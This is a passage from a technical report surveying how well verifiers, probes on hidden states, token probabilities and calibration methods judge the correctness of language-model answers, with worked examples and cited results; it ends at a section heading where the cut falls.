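Another approach is to draw attempts one at a time until the verifier accepts one. As Iyengar's formula for repeated sampling showed, the verifier's precision limits accuracy on any single problem. To see why, let a = p·TPR be the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted at a pass rate of p, and let s be the chance that the verifier accepts it, right or wrong. The first accepted attempt is the right answer on the first draw with probability a, on the second with probability (1 − s)a, on the third with probability (1 − s)²a, and so on. The sum of this series is

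a + (1 − s)a + (1 − s)²a + … = a/s,

which is the precision.

At a pass rate of 0.05, with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, a is 0.045 and s is 0.33, so accuracy cannot exceed 14%. It reaches 12% after five draws and 13% after ten. Reaching 95% accuracy on this problem with the same TPR would require a TNR of about 0.9975.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs for two sets of short coding tasks. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and much larger test suites to decide which programs were correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suites. For several of these models, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so no amount of resampling could have closed the gap.

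Iyengar later confirmed that test suites catch a smaller share of errors by strong models. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the result from Stroebl and colleagues, who count wrong programs as a share of all accepted ones, while Iyengar counts accepted programs as a share of all wrong ones. If 10% of the weak model's programs and 90% of the strong model's were right, and the tests accepted every right program, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

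#### Why later acceptances are worse

When a set mixes easy and hard problems, answers accepted after many tries are less reliable than those accepted early. The easy problems tend to get an accepted answer within an attempt or two, which leaves mostly hard ones. The generator from the start of the report has a pass rate of 0.9 on half the problems and 0.1 on the rest. With the same verifier, 75% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are right, compared with 51% on the second and 34% on the third.

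Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, accepting an answer is worthwhile only if its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1, this threshold is 50%, so the system should stop after two attempts. With a penalty of 4, it is 80%, so the system should not attempt these problems unless it can recognise the easy ones.

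Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. With a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even though they treated computation as free. The decline was much steeper for Llama-3.1-70B than for the Code Llama models, and they could not explain the difference.

#### Asking the verifier again

Repeated verification can raise the limit, but only if it reduces false acceptances relative to true ones. Iyengar compared the verdict of one judge, chosen at random from eight language models, with the majority of nine such verdicts. On GPQA, the majority accepted 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones, which multiplied the odds that an accepted answer was right by about 1.4.

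Taking a majority vote of eight judges made almost no difference on MATH-500. Acceptance of right answers rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, but acceptance of wrong ones also rose, from 50.7% to 53.4%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and when judges accept a wrong answer that often, a majority vote will almost always accept it.

### Picking the highest score

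Many systems use best-of-N, which draws a fixed number N of attempts and returns the one with the highest score. Iyengar proves that as N grows, the accuracy of this method approaches the share of right answers among those with the very highest scores. That share can be much higher or lower than the precision of all answers above a threshold.

Suppose the pass rate on a problem is 0.2. The verifier gives 60% of the right solutions a score of 0.8 and the rest 0.3. It gives 89% of the wrong solutions 0.3 and 10% of them 0.8. The last 1% contain a mistake that raises their score to 0.99. The table compares two methods. Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring of N solutions and breaks ties at random. The second method returns a random solution among those that score at least 0.8, or nothing if there are none, which counts as a failure.

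| Attempts | Right with the highest score | Right with a random accepted attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12% |
| 5 | 42% | 40% |
| 15 | 52% | 56% |
| 100 | 27% | 58% |
| 400 | 2% | 58% |

At first, more attempts help because they make a score of 0.8 more likely. Later, they mainly increase the chance of drawing a rare convincing mistake that outscores every right answer. The accept-or-reject rule levels off at 58% and never declines. A test with 15 attempts would not reveal the problem at 400, so a designer should test best-of-N with as many attempts as the finished system will use. Cobbe and colleagues observed this kind of decline in practice beyond 400 candidates.

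Best-of-N could be the better choice with a different verifier. Its accuracy would approach 100% if only right solutions scored 0.99. Iyengar found that best-of-N did better on one benchmark and worse on another with Weaver, which combines the scores of many imperfect verifiers. On MATH-500, picking the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for answers that the judges accepted. On GPQA, it gave about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% from a single call to a judge.

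In theory, the generator can also limit performance. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) cites a result that best-of-N may stop improving with more samples when the generator rarely produces good answers, and that a form of accept-or-reject sampling reduces this problem.

Tang and colleagues use the verifier's scores to guide the generator as well as to choose among its answers. Their system uses the first half of its attempts to explore, then adjusts the generator's token probabilities to make the highest-scoring attempts more likely, and draws the other half from the adjusted model. With models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, it sometimes matched ordinary best-of-N with a quarter of the attempts. The method assumes that high-scoring attempts are right more often than average. If the verifier gives a particular mistake high scores, the adjustment would make the generator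 more likely to repeat it.

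## Signals from inside the generator

Most verifiers described so far judge only what the generator wrote. A designer can also use signals from the generator itself, which differ in how much access they require. The simplest is stated confidence, which anyone can get by asking the model for a number. Token probabilities, the chances the model gave to each possible next word or word piece, require an interface that reports them. Reading hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next, requires the model's weights. Building computation graphs, which trace how parts of the network influence one another, also requires replacing some of those parts with specially trained substitutes.

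### Stated confidence

Xi and colleagues asked two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, to answer short factual questions and rate their confidence from 1 to 100. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, ten times per question. Both were overconfident, especially on questions they rarely got right. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-14B was right 6.6% of the time, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.661. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 73%.

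The ratings were also inconsistent. Qwen3-14B's confidence in mutually exclusive answers to the same question added up to 229% on average, although the total should never exceed 100%. In the pen problem, this would be like giving 90% to $120, 80% to $144 and 59% to $96.

Xi and colleagues cite a finding that may explain this. Stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will submit an answer or abstain than of whether the answer is right. It may therefore reflect the model's willingness to commit to an answer more than the strength of the evidence. Stated confidence still carried some information about correctness, with a pooled AUROC of 0.825 for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA. But it was poor at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question, with an average within-problem AUROC of 0.596 for Qwen3-14B and 0.544 for Ministral-3-8B.

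### Token probabilities

A high probability for the final answer mainly means that the answer follows from the trace. By the time the model reaches the answer in the $144 trace, the trace already contains 72 × 2, so the model is almost certain to write 144 next. The $120 answer follows from its own trace just as well, so a high probability doesn't distinguish the two.

In some models, a high answer probability can count against an answer. Althoubi fitted a score from six signals, and the weight on the log-probability of the answer tokens was +0.129 for Qwen3-8B with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. The weight was negative in all four reasoning models and positive in three of the four others. Althoubi suggests that once a model has committed to an answer through its reasoning, the probability measures how firmly it is committed.

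The reversal within one set of parameters occurred only in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both modes, at −0.379 with reasoning on and −0.080 with it off. A weight in a combined score also shows only what a signal adds to the others, so answer probability could have a negative weight and still be slightly higher for right answers. This was the case for the factual questions Xi and colleagues studied, where answer probability alone had an AUROC of 0.636 on TriviaQA for Qwen3-14B and averaged 0.586 on the other three datasets. A designer therefore has to check the direction of this signal for each model and combination of signals.

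Uncertainty over the answer tokens was similarly unstable in Althoubi's data. Within a single model, its AUROC ranged from 0.389 on one benchmark to 0.803 on another. Uncertainty over the eight sampled answers was much more dependable, with an AUROC that averaged 0.828 to 0.879 across models. Combining all six signals did not improve on plain agreement among the answers on the four benchmarks Althoubi had not used to fit the combination, where AUROC changed by an average of −0.0003.

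#### Confidence during a trace

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) measured how answer probabilities change as a model reasons. They cut traces from five open models at every tenth of their length, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability of each multiple-choice option. Accuracy rose as the models were given more of the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, it rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace. Replacing the trace with random words or with reasoning about another question removed nearly all of the gain, so the gain depended on the content of the reasoning.

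Confidence rose for both right and wrong answers as the trace got longer. The gap between average confidence in right and wrong answers stayed about the same on GPQA-Diamond and shrank for most models on MMLU-Pro. The rise makes a fixed threshold more permissive later in the trace. Suppose confidence rises from 60% to 90% on right answers and from 50% to 80% on wrong ones. A gate with a threshold of 75% would reject both early in the trace and accept both at the end, although the gap stays at 10 points.

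Formatting can also distort these probabilities. In 27% of its traces, Qwen3-8B used a command that draws a box around the answer. The command made the model favour option A when asked for a single letter, and its accuracy dropped over the last tenth of the trace.

In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) used how uncertainty changed over the whole trace instead of its final level. They computed three measures of uncertainty at each token, for both the next token and the eventual answer, which gave six series. From each series they took five features: the average in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, the slope, and how closely the series followed a straight line. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in traces that ended in right answers.

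On GSM8K, a simple classifier using all thirty features had an AUROC of 0.727 to 0.807 across five small models. On the logic problems of ProntoQA, it reached 0.799 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.519 and 0.550 for two of the others. Each model answered each question once, so these AUROCs compare only answers to different problems. One of the three measures requires the model's weights, but the other two did about as well on their own.

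### How a linear probe works

The simplest hidden-state probe, a linear probe, reads one hidden state h, which in Qwen3-14B is a list of 5,120 numbers, and computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The probe multiplies each number in h by its own weight in w, adds the results and a constant b, and uses σ to turn the total into a probability that the answer is right. To train it, researchers have the generator attempt many problems, save the hidden state at a chosen point in each trace, and label the trace 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They then choose w and b to minimise

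(1/N) Σ [−yᵢ log pᵢ − (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (1/C) ‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is the label of trace i and pᵢ the probe's score for it. The first term penalises confident mistakes. The second discourages large weights, which helps to prevent the probe from memorising its training data, and a smaller C makes this penalty stronger. The generator itself does not change.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the probe's weights were 2 and −1, with a constant of −0.5. If the $120 trace produces the state (1.5, 0.3), the total is 3 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 2.2 and the score is 0.90. If the $144 trace produces (1.4, 0.5), the total is 1.8 and the score is 0.86. A trace on a much harder problem might produce (0.2, 1.1), for a score of 0.23. This probe would clearly separate the hard problem from the easy one but barely separate the two pen traces.

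In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) point out that the problem and the trace so far completely determine the hidden states. A probe therefore has no evidence beyond the text. But the network has already processed that text, which may make signs of an error easier to find.

### Early evidence that hidden states reveal correctness

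Reasoning models often reach an answer, doubt it and try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had another model extract and grade the intermediate answer in each part. They then trained probes to predict this grade from the hidden state at the end of each part. The probes could have a hidden layer, but in many cases a linear probe worked about as well.

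The probes predicted correctness well on math problems. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.80 on the harder AIME problems, but only 0.67 on logic puzzles. Across six reasoning models and four datasets, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.01 to 0.14. A probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not trained for long reasoning, did much worse on MATH than one trained on its reasoning counterpart.

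Some of the signal appeared before the model had written an answer. One probe was already about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a part of the reasoning, and its accuracy peaked at 79% at the end of the part. Zhang and colleagues interpret the early signal as information about the coming answer. It could also reflect how hard the problem is, since their figures pool many problems.

Stopping reasoning once the probe scored an intermediate answer high enough cut token use by 24% without lowering accuracy. Part of that saving could come from detecting easy problems, where the first answer is usually right.

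The probes transferred unevenly. A probe trained on MATH and applied to AIME had an AUROC of 0.76, nearly as good as one trained on AIME itself, but its ECE was 0.28 instead of 0.10. A probe trained on GSM8K scored only 0.56 on the logic puzzles.

### Well calibrated, but weak at choosing answers

Xi and colleagues separated the two abilities that Zhang and colleagues had measured together. They trained linear probes on about 10,000 TriviaQA traces per model, using the hidden state just before the answer. The probes worked best at layers about 60% of the way through the network. They then applied the probes, without retraining, to three other sets of factual questions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

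| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe | Probe's pooled AUROC | Probe's within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.948 | 0.743 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.913 | 0.700 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.826 | 0.587 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.705 | 0.561 |

Across both models, the probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of stated confidence, and its AUROC and Brier score were better on every dataset. On SimpleQA, though, its Brier score was 0.076, worse than the roughly 0.06 obtained by assigning every answer the average accuracy of 6.6% as its confidence. Nobody would know that average in advance for new questions, but the comparison shows that a probe can be much better than stated confidence and still be a weak verifier.

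The probe's within-problem AUROC, averaged over the four datasets, was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. Its high pooled AUROC therefore comes mostly from separating questions the model can answer from those it can't. Within a problem, an answer's frequency among the ten attempts predicted correctness about as well, with AUROCs of 0.637 and 0.669.

This made the probe a poor way to choose among answers. With 32 attempts by Qwen3-14B at each TriviaQA question, the attempt with the highest probe score was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 77.1% for a majority vote, although at least one attempt was right on 87.9% of questions. On NQ-open, the probe did worse than the vote, at 45.8% against 49.2%.

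Confident misconceptions were a problem for every signal. In a separate experiment, Xi and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer in every order, the probe's average score was 0.67, and the other confidence measures were about as high or higher. A generator that always subtracts the broken pens from the boxes would probably get a high score for $144 too.

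### Teaching the model to state the probe's score

Many users have access only to a model's text, so they cannot run a probe. Xi and colleagues therefore used the probe to teach the model to state better confidence, in five steps:

1. The model writes 20 traces for each TriviaQA training question, each with an answer and a stated confidence.
2. The probe scores every trace.
3. A program replaces the stated confidence, including any mention of it in the reasoning, with the probe's score.
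4. Another language model checks that the wording fits the new number. For each question, the researchers keep the first trace that passes, starting with those closest to the question's average score.
5. They fine-tune the base version of the model, from before its reasoning training, on 10,000 of these traces.

In one trace, the model names York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, when the right answer is Glasgow, and gives a confidence of 85. The probe's score is 0.665, so the program changes 85 to 66 but leaves the answer as York. The training corrects the confidence without showing the model which answers are right.

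A variant replaces the confidence number in each trace with the average probe score for that question. Averaging keeps the probe's stronger signal about the question and discards its weaker signal about differences between answers. For Qwen3-14B, training on these traces lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.178 to 0.012 on TriviaQA, and from 0.542 to 0.099 on average across the other three datasets. The same training with the original confidence numbers lowered it only to 0.159 and 0.522.

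The obvious alternative to a probe is to label each question with the model's actual accuracy over its 20 attempts. These labels estimated accuracy better than the probe did on the training questions, but the student trained on them was worse, with an average ECE of 0.227 on the three other datasets. When the researchers assigned the same values to traces in the probe's order, the ECE fell to 0.145. They suggest that the probe's ranking is easier to learn because it comes from the model's own hidden states. Actual accuracy also varies for reasons not reflected in those states, so the student can only memorise that variation.

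ConfTuner, a rival method that trains only the final confidence number, ranked answers better on the other three datasets, with an average AUROC of 0.815 compared with 0.785. But some of its traces also contained a confidence number during the reasoning, and in 28% of those, it differed from the final number by more than 20 points. With the probe's labels, a gap that large appeared in 0.1% of all responses.

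Improving the model's stated confidence did little to help choose among its answers. With 16 attempts per TriviaQA question, a vote weighted by the improved confidence was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 78.6% for a plain vote, a difference that could be chance. Picking the most confident attempt did slightly worse, at 77.8%.

### Which failures a probe misses

A generator can give a wrong answer because the problem is too hard for it or because it made a mistake on a problem it could have solved. Subhnil and colleagues separated these cases by restarting wrong traces from many intermediate points and measuring how often the continuations reached the right answer. They called the continuation from a point hopeless if the success rate was 10% or less there and at every later point.

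This gives three types of failure. In a capability gap, the outlook is hopeless before the generator writes anything. In a near miss, the outlook never becomes hopeless, even though the trace ends in a wrong answer. In the third type, which the researchers call a PIT, the outlook starts better and becomes hopeless at a particular step.

Suppose 60% of fresh attempts at the pen problem reach $120. If only 2% of continuations from any point after the step 12 − 3 = 9 do, that step ruined the trace. If 30% of continuations still correct the mistake and reach $120, even when they start from the end of the trace, the trace is a near miss. If only 4% of fresh attempts reach $120 and continuations from later points succeed no more often, the problem is a capability gap for that generator.

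Subhnil and colleagues trained probes on hidden states from the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, using 144,000 traces per model on hard mathematics problems. Their main probe is a small transformer that reads the hidden states of successive steps, so it can learn more complex patterns than a linear probe. It predicted correctness with a pooled AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven text features, such as the frequency of sentences that check earlier work, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one.

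The probe's advantage was real but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful gain. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, so the two signals were partly complementary. When the researchers removed the effects of trace length, problem difficulty and three other variables, the probe's AUROC fell to about 0.73 and 0.72.

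Although the probe was well calibrated overall, it gave many wrong traces a score of 0.5 or higher.

| Type of failure | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Ruined by one step | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 49.0% | 46.6% |

When most traces are right, a gate can accept wrong ones even if its scores are well calibrated. For example, about 30% of the traces scored 0.7 should be wrong, and a gate with a threshold of 0.5 accepts every trace with that score. At this threshold, the gate would catch about half of the near misses but only a fifth of the 8B model's other failures.

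Some of the difference between near misses and ruined traces could come from difficulty or length. But when the researchers controlled for these and two other variables, the probe still missed ruined traces more often, by 12.5 percentage points for the 8B model and 3.7 for the 4B model. The pattern also depends on how they trained the probe. A second probe, trained on the success rates of continuations, usually gave near misses higher scores than ruined traces. The two probes differed in several other ways, so the difference in training labels may not be the only cause.

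#### Finding the ruinous step

Knowing which step ruined a trace would let the generator restart from just before that step. The researchers trained another probe to find this step in completed traces by the 4B model. Because the step tends to come late, they compared the probe with a rule that always picks the point a fixed fraction of the way through the trace. The rule came within two steps of the correct one 46.9% of the time, and the probe 46.3%. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs.

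Averaging five such probes gave a gain of 2.6 points under one of two training settings. For the 8B model, the researchers tested only a probe that estimates success rates at each step, and it also did worse than the rule.

The hidden states may still encode the location of the step. The researchers labelled steps using only 4 to 16 continuations per point, which made the labels noisy. For about half of the traces, they also mistakenly took the last step's hidden state from an earlier step. Both problems could hide a real signal, so the results are stronger evidence against these particular probes than against probing hidden states in general.

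### Comparing a trace with past successes and failures

CLUE is a simpler way to read hidden states. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, measure how each layer's hidden state changes between the start and end of the reasoning:

Δh = h(end) − h(start).

They average these changes over 10,000 correct traces and, separately, over 10,000 incorrect ones, all on competition mathematics. To verify a new trace, CLUE calculates its Δh and measures its distance from each average:

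d = (1/L) Σ ‖Δhₗ − vₗ‖,

where L is the number of layers, Δhₗ is the change in layer l, and vₗ is the average change in that layer. CLUE accepts the trace if it lies closer to the average success than to the average failure. There are no weights to train, although the method still needs thousands of labelled traces.

On AIME 2024 problems, CLUE accepted 72.9% of the right solutions written by Nemotron, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and rejected 87.4% of the wrong ones, so acceptance multiplied the odds that a solution was right by 5.8. For solutions by the stronger Polaris-4B, it accepted 89.5% of the right ones but rejected only 51.3% of the wrong ones, a factor of 1.8. GPT-4o read only the final write-ups of the same Polaris solutions and did slightly better, with a factor of 2.3. It is a much older judge than those available today.

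Liang and colleagues also used CLUE to choose among 64 answers to the same problem by taking a majority vote among the 16 traces closest to the average success. For Nemotron on AIME 2024, this raised accuracy from 56.7% with an ordinary vote to 70.0%. Recognising easy problems cannot explain this gain. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain is four problems. In the five other combinations of model and AIME year, the method gained at most two.

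Science questions from GPQA were a harder test because CLUE's stored traces were all mathematical. For two of the three models, the trace CLUE ranked highest was right less often than a majority vote. For Polaris-4B, it was right 52.5% of the time, slightly worse than the 55.2% expected from a random attempt. Voting among the top 16 traces did better, with gains of 0 to 3 percentage points over an ordinary vote.

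On WebInstruct, a broader set of questions in subjects such as law and finance, CLUE correctly classified 60.4% of Nemotron's solutions and 59.2% of Polaris's, even with stored traces from the same dataset. The reported class counts imply that rejecting every solution would have scored about 68% for Nemotron and 56% for Polaris. CLUE beat GPT-4o in this test, but it was not useful on its own for deciding which solutions to accept.

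Liang and colleagues found little separation between right and wrong traces in models trained only to imitate good solutions, and more in models trained by reinforcement learning. They suggest that imitation gives a model few examples of failure. But Zhang and colleagues' probes worked well, even though most of the models they studied had learned by imitation. A trained probe may find a signal that CLUE misses, since CLUE gives every number in a hidden state equal weight. The studies also used different tests. CLUE was used to choose among answers to one problem, while the probes' AUROC pooled answers to many problems.

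CLUE's baselines did not include trace length, so some of its success could come from length affecting Δh. The first version of the CLUE paper called right and wrong traces geometrically separable. The later conference version, *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes the differences between them as measurable.

### Checking the computation behind each step

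Circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV) examines how the network produces a step. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not trained for long reasoning. They first replaced part of each layer with a transcoder, which is trained to reproduce that part's output using a small number of active features. People can interpret some of these features, such as one associated with multiplication.

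CRV builds an attribution graph for each reasoning step. The graph's nodes are the input words, the active features and the possible outputs, and its links show how strongly one node influences another. CRV summarises the graph with measures such as the number of active features, their strength and how densely they connect. A classifier uses these measures to predict whether the step is right.

CRV had an AUROC of 0.925 on steps in synthetic arithmetic problems, 0.759 on true-or-false logic expressions and 0.702 on GSM8K word problems. It beat every alternative the researchers tested, but it did much worse on types of problem it had not seen in training. Each column below is a test set, and the bottom row shows the best of the simpler methods.

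| CRV trained on | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| Best simpler method | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

CRV trained on arithmetic did poorly on word problems, even though these also involve arithmetic. Training it on all three tasks restored most of the performance, but that requires labelled errors from each kind of problem the gate will check.

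CRV would also raise too many false alarms in practice. At a threshold that catches 95% of wrong steps, it would flag 37% of the right steps in arithmetic and 80% of those in GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as too computationally intensive for routine verification and present it as a tool for studying errors.

CRV did help the researchers correct one error. Asked to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model found 5 + 9 = 14 but then wrote 7 × 14 = 98, multiplying before it had added the second 7. Like 12 − 3 = 9 in the pen problem, the equation is true but does not belong in the solution. CRV flagged the step and identified an unusually active multiplication feature. When the researchers switched that feature off, the model added first and reached the right answer, 147. This result is stronger evidence than a correlation that the feature contributed to the mistake, but it comes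 from a single case.

CRV's lead over ordinary probes may not carry over to reasoning models. On the same three tasks, hidden-state probes scored only 0.53 to 0.56. But Zhang and colleagues had found that probes on this model did much worse than probes on its reasoning counterpart, though their probes predicted whole answers instead of single steps. The same difference affects a comparison by Grünefeld and colleagues, who present their uncertainty features' 0.783 for final answers on GSM8K as an improvement on CRV's 0.702 for individual steps.

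Transcoder features may also help decide whether another attempt is worthwhile. Subhnil and colleagues used them to distinguish problems beyond the generator's ability from those where one step had ruined a promising attempt. The features improved AUROC over the best method without internal signals by 0.055 for the 8B model and 0.049 for the 4B model. But the classifier works only on completed traces with wrong answers, so a system deciding whether to retry would first need another verifier to establish that the answer is wrong.

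## Why calibration fails on unseen problems

To calibrate a verifier, a designer needs problems with known answers. The gate then uses its scores on problems whose answers nobody knows yet. A score of 0.9 keeps its meaning only if the new solutions with this score are right as often as the old ones were. Four kinds of change can break this:

- The pass rate changes, but right solutions still look like the earlier right ones and wrong solutions like the earlier wrong ones.
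- The problems get harder.
- The subject or the answer format changes.
- A different generator writes the solutions.

The first change doesn't alter the ranking of solutions, and it shifts their scores by an amount the designer can calculate. The other three usually also affect how well the verifier separates right solutions from wrong ones, and the designer can't correct for that just by knowing the new pass rate. The changes tend to occur together, since a harder exam also lowers the pass rate.

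### Correcting for a different pass rate

Let s be a calibrated score, and let L be how many times more often right solutions get this score than wrong ones do. At the old pass rate p, Bayes' rule gives

s/(1 − s) = p/(1 − p) × L.

If only the pass rate changes, to p′, then L stays the same, and the right score s′ for the same solution satisfies

s′/(1 − s′) = p′/(1 − p′) × L.

Dividing the second equation by the first removes L:

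s′/(1 − s′) = s/(1 − s) × [p′/(1 − p′)] / [p/(1 − p)].

The correction multiplies a score's odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones. When the pass rate falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the prior odds fall from 4:1 to 1:4, so the ratio is 1/16. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9:1, which become 9:16, or a probability of 0.36. A score of 0.8 becomes 0.20, 0.95 becomes 0.54, and 0.99 becomes 0.86. A solution needs an old score of about 0.993 to have a 90% chance of being right at the new pass rate.

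The correction never changes the order of two scores, so every AUROC stays the same. Only the meaning of the threshold changes.

This formula is safest when used to undo a balance that the designer imposed. A verifier trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions gives scores suited to a pass rate of 0.5. If the generator's real pass rate is 0.8, the correction multiplies the odds by four, so a score of 0.5 becomes 0.8. If the real pass rate is 0.2, it divides the odds by four, so a score of 0.9 becomes 0.69.

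The formula can also make scores less accurate. The earlier verifier recognises only whether a problem is easy or hard, and scores every solution 0.9 or 0.1 accordingly. If the share of easy problems falls from 50% to 10%, the pass rate falls from 0.5 to 0.18. Solutions to easy problems are still right 90% of the time, so the scores need no correction, but the formula would lower 0.9 to 0.66. It fails because L has changed. Most right solutions used to come from easy problems, and now only half do. A designer should therefore apply the correction only when the score does not already reflect whatever changed the pass rate.

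The new pass rate is also hard to know without labelled answers. One way to estimate it is from the share of solutions that the verifier accepts. Solving the earlier formula for coverage for p gives

p = (share accepted − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR − (1 − TNR)).

If a verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7 accepts 42% of the new solutions, the estimated fraction of correct solutions is (0.42 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.2. This estimate is valid only if both rates are the same on the new solutions as they were during calibration.

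### When the error rates change too

Zhou and colleagues found in tests that verifiers accept fewer right solutions to harder problems and catch fewer errors by stronger generators. The invented cases below start from the same verifier. The second-to-last column shows the precision a designer would expect after correcting for the true pass rate.

| Change | Pass rate | TPR | TNR | AUROC | Expected precision | Actual precision |
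|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 92% | 92% |
| Lower pass rate only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 43% | 43% |
| Harder problems | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 43% | 33% |
| Generator with subtler errors | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 92% | 86% |
| Such a generator at a low pass rate | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 43% | 27% |

The bottom row is even worse if the designer has to estimate the pass rate. The verifier accepts 66% of the solutions, mostly because it misses so many errors, so the formula gives an estimated pass rate of 0.6. The designer would then expect a precision of 82% and get 27%, because without labels they can't tell whether the generator makes fewer errors or makes errors that are harder to catch.

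A new subject or answer format is less predictable, because it can raise or lower either rate. Althoubi compared how four signals performed on MATH-500 and on the other four benchmarks combined. Moving from MATH-500 to the others lowered the AUROC of agreement among sampled answers by 0.094 to 0.167 for seven of the eight models, and barely changed it for the eighth. Part of this loss comes from the format, since lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions limit any such signal. A hidden-state probe got worse for six models, by up to 0.211, but improved by 0.084 and 0.152 for the two Olmo-3 models. The log-probability of the whole trace became a better signal for six models, and length was the only signal that got worse for all eight.

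A verifier's AUROC can fall on new problems even when the verifier has not become worse at its task. The verifier that can tell only whether a problem is easy or hard has a pooled AUROC of 0.90 on an even mix of the two. On hard problems alone, it gives every solution a score of 0.1, so its AUROC is 0.5, although its scores are still perfectly calibrated. It ranks solutions only by the difficulty of their problems, and it cannot detect any difference in difficulty within this set.

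### Rescaling the scores

The standard way to correct scores on the wrong scale is to use solutions with known outcomes to fit a function that turns each raw score s into a better-calibrated one. Two common versions work on the score's log-odds, z = log(s/(1 − s)).

Temperature scaling divides the logit z by a number T. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.99 becomes 0.91, which suits a verifier whose scores are too extreme in both directions. A score of 0.5 does not change, and no score can move from one side of 0.5 to the other. Temperature scaling is therefore unsuitable for correcting for a large change in pass rate, which may require turning 0.9 into 0.36.

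Platt scaling also adds a constant:

s′ = σ(az + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

Correcting for a change in the pass rate is the special case where a = 1 and b is the log of the ratio of new to old prior odds. If the pass rate falls from 0.8 to 0.2, b is log(1/16), or about −2.77.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score should never lead to a lower new one. It sorts the solutions by score, and wherever a higher-scoring group was right less often than the group below it, it merges the two and gives both their average accuracy. Suppose four groups of equal size score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and are right 30%, 50%, 40% and 70% of the time. The new scores are 0.30, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.70. The method can fit any rising curve, but it needs more data than the other two because it estimates many values instead of one or two.

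All three methods calculate the new score from the old score alone. If a verifier gives the $120 and $144 solutions to the pen problem 0.9 each, their new scores will also be equal. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive a keep every pair of solutions in order. Isotonic regression can create ties but cannot break them. Rescaling therefore cannot separate right from wrong answers to the same problem if the verifier's original scores don't.

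Calibration methods that adjust a score using only the score itself cannot treat two kinds of problem differently. Suppose solutions with a score of 0.8 are right 70% of the time on familiar problems and 20% of the time on harder ones. A function fitted on the familiar problems turns 0.8 into 0.7 for both kinds. Fitting it on an equal mix gives 0.45, which is wrong for both. Park and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to calibrate process reward models (PRMs) with temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning, which replaces each score with the share of successes in its bin. These methods often helped with weak generators, whose scores were too high almost everywhere, but they typically did badly on harder problems from outside the calibration set.

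### Process reward models that expect too much success

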